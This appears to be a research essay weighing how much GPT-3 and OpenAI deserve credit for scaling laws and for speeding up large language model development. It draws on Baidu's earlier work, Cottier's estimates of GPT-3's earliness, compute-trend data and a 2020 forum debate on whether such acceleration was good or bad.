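In late 2024, people in the AI industry argued about whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a news report on the argument, says people broadly credit the discovery to OpenAI's 2020 paper. It also cites a podcast in which Dario Amodei, who co-wrote that paper, recalled working on speech recognition at Baidu in late 2014 and noticing that the models improved when he gave them more data, made them bigger and trained them longer.

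That November, Time's *Is AI progress slowing down* credited Baidu's researchers with showing in 2017 that the gains from scaling were mathematically predictable, and OpenAI with noticing the same trend in 2020 and coining the term "scaling laws". A month later Andrew Ng, formerly Baidu's chief scientist, called his team's result "a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws" in the opening letter of The Batch's *Phi-4 Breaks Size Barrier, HunyuanVideo Narrows Open Source Gap*.

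Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published more than two years before Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Scaling laws literature review* says that the modern study of the subject "arguably started" with the Baidu group. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs were earlier than Baidu by a much wider margin. In 2022, before the argument over credit broke out, Caballero and colleagues divided it among four groups. In their account Cortes and colleagues came first, Hestness and colleagues showed that the curve holds over many orders of magnitude, Rosenfeld and colleagues extended it to model size, and Kaplan and colleagues extended it to training compute and brought it "to the mainstream". This division seems about right, and it leaves little to dispute between Baidu and OpenAI.

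The argument also conflated several claims. Amodei's memory from 2014 supports only the claim that scaling brings gains, although he and his colleagues measured a power law for speech soon afterwards. The reposted report describes the scaling law as the principle that more data and more parameters make a model more intelligent. Neither Baidu nor OpenAI had shown that, because both measured prediction error rather than intelligence.

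Credit for the push to scale is hard to divide between companies because researchers moved between them. Amodei went from Baidu to Google and then to OpenAI. Mostofa Patwary and Sharan Narang co-wrote the 2017 Baidu paper, and by 2019 Patwary was working on Megatron-LM at NVIDIA and Narang on T5 at Google. NVIDIA and Google therefore each employed someone who had measured the scaling curves first-hand, and neither had to learn of them from OpenAI.

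GPT-3 deserves very little credit for discovering the scaling trend, because Kaplan and colleagues had already drawn the line. GPT-3 was a hard test of that line, which Gwern and others had suspected would bend. The fame nevertheless went to OpenAI. Less than nine months after the GPT-3 paper, the DeepMind theorist Marcus Hutter wrote in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) that the recent papers on scaling laws had come "most notably" from OpenAI. He was looking for the simplest model that could produce a power law with any exponent.

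According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Sutskever and Amodei have said that the discovery of scaling laws led them to build ever larger systems. If so, the scaling laws deserve some of the credit for GPT-3. Amodei co-wrote the paper on scaling laws, so he isn't a neutral judge.

### Demonstrating what scale yields

GPT-3 deserves much more credit for demonstrating what scale could do. A manager can't tell from a curve of falling loss whether the model at the end of it will be useful. GPT-3 showed that a model at one point on the curve was useful, and because OpenAI had hardly changed the design since GPT-2, size was the obvious explanation for the improvement. Google had changed its training methods along with the size of its models, so it was harder to tell how much of its results came from size.

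Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, heard something similar from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. The researcher said that before GPT-3, other groups were training bigger models every few months and getting better results, but "it wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient".

GPT-2 is GPT-3's main rival for the credit. It impressed fewer people, but they included some of the people who built GPT-3, and GPT-3 can't have persuaded those who had already decided to build it. Frontier Voices' *Scaling Laws*, a secondhand summary of public remarks, reports that Amodei traces his belief in scaling laws to GPT-2 in 2019, and that he says it took years to convince OpenAI's leaders. He told Patel that he had held the idea since 2017. Both can be true if he had a hypothesis in 2017 and good evidence for it two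 years later. His remark about OpenAI's leaders is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's pleas for hardware in 2017.

GPT-3 was striking enough to prompt people outside OpenAI to start a new organisation. Cottier's *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) mentions that Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective, to replicate GPT-3. The group fell short, reaching 20 billion parameters on computers a cloud company lent it for free.

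Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training software. The software deserves more notice than it usually gets. NVIDIA first published its Megatron-LM code in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, and Meta, AI21 Labs and others later used it to build their own large models. OpenAI didn't release equivalent tools, so although GPT-3 gave other groups a reason to build such models, much of what they needed to do it came from NVIDIA.

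### The argument of August 2020

By 22 August 2020, 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a comparable model. Participants in an internet forum for people who worry about advanced AI were arguing at the time about whether OpenAI's work had hastened the danger. One, citing Gwern, reasoned that if nobody else with enough money was interested, much larger models would probably have been years away without OpenAI.

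A sceptic of OpenAI's importance replied that the other companies could also see that bigger models were better, even if they would never bet on scale as a path to general intelligence. For a training run costing less than $5 million, it made no practical difference whether the hoped-for return was a hundred million dollars or a hundred trillion. NVIDIA had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its software. Such companies would keep "scaling up one paper at a time", whereas OpenAI's convictions let it make the same progress in one step. The sceptic put the difference at a few years at most.

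The main reply, which closely matches the argument of Gwern's essay, was that companies often fail to do things that are obvious and profitable. Whether anyone attempts this kind of research depends on two quantities multiplied together:

resources × fanaticism > constant

(Another reader pointed out that the original comment had the inequality reversed.) On this formula, a company with ten times the money needs only a tenth of the conviction. But rich companies had so little conviction that nobody trained AlexNet until the experiment cost only around $1,000. Many firms could have paid for it years earlier. If general AI might be only a decade or so away, a few years would decide who got there first.

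The sceptic granted that a few years could change who owned the technology, but doubted that a gap of that size mattered for AI safety research. The sceptic added that fanaticism is rare when there are no results, and that AI had many results by 2020. The sceptic also thought it unfair to ignore GShard, a very large mixture-of-experts model that Google had published that summer.

Later events support parts of both positions. Other companies followed within a few years, as the sceptic expected. Cottier found nine "GPT-3-like" models up to 2022. To meet his definition, a model had to use all its parameters on every input, take at least 10^23 operations to train, and be trained on a sensible amount of data. But all nine came after GPT-3, so they aren't evidence of what would have happened without it. The 86 days of silence aren't evidence of that either, because DeepMind was about to start training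 Gopher in secret.

The idea that a few years' lead would be decisive has held up less well, at least in terms of size. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, more than twice as many as OpenAI's GPT-4.

Norbert Wiener's point about the atomic bomb, that knowing a problem can be solved is half the work, fits the formula well. In August 2020 terms, the GPT-3 paper raised everyone's conviction without their having to spend anything. This describes DeepMind and Google fairly well, since they had the money and, according to Rethink Priorities, mainly lacked an appreciation of how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. It is a poor description of smaller groups, because knowing that GPT-3 existed didn't give them computing power or engineers.

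GPT-3 was a less decisive demonstration than a bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. GPT-2 had already shown some of the benefits of scale, and people could study GPT-3's scores and still disagree in good faith about whether scaling was a path to advanced AI.

### How early was GPT-3?

Cottier tried to work out when experts, just before GPT-3's release, would have expected a model like it. He combined three estimates:

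| Basis | Months after GPT-3's actual release | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Trend for language models, allowing the largest to lie ten times above it | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 10.9 |

So GPT-3 came about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months.

The 25-month figure is the shakiest. A typical notable system would have reached GPT-3's compute in June 2022 if the trend had continued, but nobody expects the largest language model in the world to be typical. Cottier recognised this and reduced the weight accordingly. Leaving the figure out altogether gives

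(1.0 + 2.4) / 0.7 ≈ 4.9 months

Less than half of the original estimate remains.

The two-month figure was his attempt to deal with this problem. He noticed that language models often used about ten times more compute than their trend line predicted. Google's Meena chatbot, for example, took 1.1 × 10^23 operations when the trend was around 10^22. He therefore looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and found late July 2020.

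The estimate depends heavily on that factor of ten, which he chose by looking at a chart. By his readings, the trend roughly tripled between January and late July 2020, so each factor of ten corresponds to about a year. GPT-3 would have been about 14 months early, instead of two, with no allowance, and late with an allowance of thirty.

The researcher who had said that scale wasn't obviously the main ingredient also thought that GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". This is an estimate of GPT-3's influence, but Cottier used it as a clue to what the field had expected.

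Cottier's interval of 5 to 17 months excludes both the two-month estimate, to which he gave half the weight, and the 25-month estimate. Averaging several figures narrows the interval only if their errors are independent, and two of these figures come from the same data and trend. Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider. Any figure from zero to about two years seems defensible. His explanation for the surprise, that OpenAI was willing to spend more on one language model than its competitors were, is plausible whichever figure is right.

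### What DeepMind was already doing

Cottier estimated GPT-3's influence separately from how early it came. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models by six months at Google and DeepMind, the two laboratories best able to copy it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether the effect came from inside knowledge before the paper appeared, from the paper, or from the excitement once people could try the model.

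Part of his evidence came from Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Irving told him that the Gopher team had already started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". The team wanted the models for communication and for alignment research, including ways for AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

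Both sides of the August 2020 argument got something wrong about DeepMind. It had the resources and was already interested in scaling, contrary to what Gwern's supporters assumed. But its researchers weren't seeking a market advantage, which was the motive the sceptic had relied on.

How much the push mattered depends on how far the project would have got without it. A few researchers can start work on larger language models on their own, but training Gopher took 920 hours in a Google data centre, which required the organisation's support. The project also may not have been wholly independent of OpenAI, since researchers who change jobs take their opinions about what works with them, even if they share nothing confidential. Any such influence would count towards OpenAI's credit but not GPT-3's, because it began before the GPT-3 paper came out.

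### Training compute before and after 2020

As far as anyone can measure, the compute used in the largest training runs did not begin to grow faster after 2020, as it should have if GPT-3 had set off a wave of spending.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, examined 123 notable systems and found that a new trend began in late 2015, when large companies started training some models, the earliest being AlphaGo, with 10 to 100 times the usual amount of compute. The compute used to train these models doubled about every ten months from then until 2022, with no sign of another new trend at GPT-3. The evidence is thin because fewer than twenty models qualified as large, and Sevilla and colleagues chose them by intuition before justifying the choice with a statistical threshold.

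Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as much data. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when released, and excluded two versions of AlphaGo as outliers. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. The date is uncertain, but the likely range ends in August 2019, before GPT-3. The change was also a slowdown, whereas a boom begun by GPT-3 would have shown up as faster growth.

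The compute used for the ten largest language models had been growing very fast, but growth slowed to roughly fivefold a year from about June 2020, close to GPT-3's release. Epoch attributes the slowdown to language models having caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind after starting from a low base. The slowdown could have begun anytime from April 2019 to December 2021, so its timing near GPT-3's release may be a coincidence.

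A simple forecast makes the same point. Before GPT-3, compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Someone who extended those rates from GPT-3 to the release of GPT-4, 2.8 years later, would have predicted between

3 × 10^23 × 3.2^2.8 ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations

and

3 × 10^23 × 6.9^2.8 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Companies kept scaling at about the rate expected from the earlier history.

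This forecast takes GPT-3's size as its starting point, but that size looks less extraordinary beside Google's 2016 neural translation system, which took about 79 petaflop/s-days to train. Less than four years later, GPT-3 took 46 times as much, which is growth of about 2.8-fold a year. The translation system was far above the trend for its time, so this comparison makes GPT-3 look more ordinary than it was. Still, Google had evidently been funding large training runs for language systems since well before OpenAI built its first GPT.

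GPT-3 may still have made a difference. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending, and someone has to approve each increase. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that cost $100,000 in 2016 would cost $3.3 million in 2020 and $46 million in 2023. A research department might approve the $100,000 run without much discussion, but the $46 million run requires a chief executive who believes in it.

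So GPT-3 may have kept the trend going without making it steeper. There are hints that the trend was slowing. A 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov found that the compute used to train the largest models had a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues, who cite the analysis, suspect that a small sample and the treatment of all models as a single trend misled him. We can't tell from the compute data whether managers would have backed away from larger models without GPT-3, because the trend would look the same whether or not it had depended on GPT-3.

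One of the best-known investments, Microsoft's $1 billion in OpenAI, came ten months before GPT-3, so GPT-3 could not have caused it. The clearest surge in spending came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are a more obvious cause of it than GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, new computing capacity from AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

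ChatGPT is also a strong rival to GPT-3 for the credit for persuading researchers. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, analysed 16,979 papers on large language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were new to the subject. These newcomers had not published on language models by the time ChatGPT came out, even though GPT-3 had been available for more than two years. Some may have already started their projects by then, however, and a fast-growing field always has many newcomers. GPT-3 also deserves some of the credit for ChatGPT's influence, because ChatGPT ran on one of its descendants.

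GPT-3 probably changed what laboratories spent money on more than how much they spent. The largest training run of 2017 produced a program that plays Go. By 2023 the largest runs were producing language models, and GPT-3 had shown why a company might prefer to train one.

### The same number as blame

People who agree on how much GPT-3 sped up large language models can still disagree about whether the speedup was good. If it brought the models forward by six months, people who expect AI to cure diseases will count on cures arriving that much earlier, while those who expect it to cause a catastrophe will see six months less to prevent one.

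How much credit GPT-3 deserves depends on what it is compared with. One contributor to the 2020 discussion suggested comparing the real world with one in which OpenAI never existed but its researchers did. In that world Sutskever might have stayed at Google, which had far more GPUs. Perhaps he would have persuaded Google to build something like GPT-3 sooner, or lost the argument to people who wanted the GPUs for something else. If he would have persuaded Google, OpenAI as a company deserves neither credit nor blame for the timing.

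Reaching GPT-3 six months early also doesn't mean reaching every later system six months early. If the supply of chips and electricity limits the size of models, a laboratory that starts early meets the same limit as everyone else, and its early start gradually stops mattering. The gain lasts longer if the main constraint is a lack of belief that scaling works. Epoch found that language models grew more slowly once they had caught up with the frontier, which suggests that part of the early gain was temporary.

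Not everyone who fears advanced AI regrets that GPT-3 came early. A participant in the same discussion compared the models that people could already build for much less than tens of billions of dollars to uranium lying around, which OpenAI was refining in microgram quantities. The participant thought the worst case would be for researchers to solve all the hard conceptual problems first and scale up last, because the final step to superhuman AI would then be trivial and sudden. By that reasoning, scaling early, while models are still weak, lets everyone see what is coming.

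That is a reasonable defence of building GPT-3, but a weaker defence of publishing it. Cottier argues that when AI technology spreads, more developers get close to the leader, which tends to start a race and make all of them less willing to put resources into safety. His best guess is that this spread also speeds up overall progress, because more people work on making AI capable than on scrutinising it. According to Toby Shevlane, some researchers worried about such risks thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model, because the paper showed everyone the benefits of scale.

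OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper to try to limit the harm, by about four months on Cottier's estimate, though one of its senior members thought this was too short to matter much. If a four-month delay is trivial, it is hard to treat the six months by which GPT-3 may have sped up Google and DeepMind as important.
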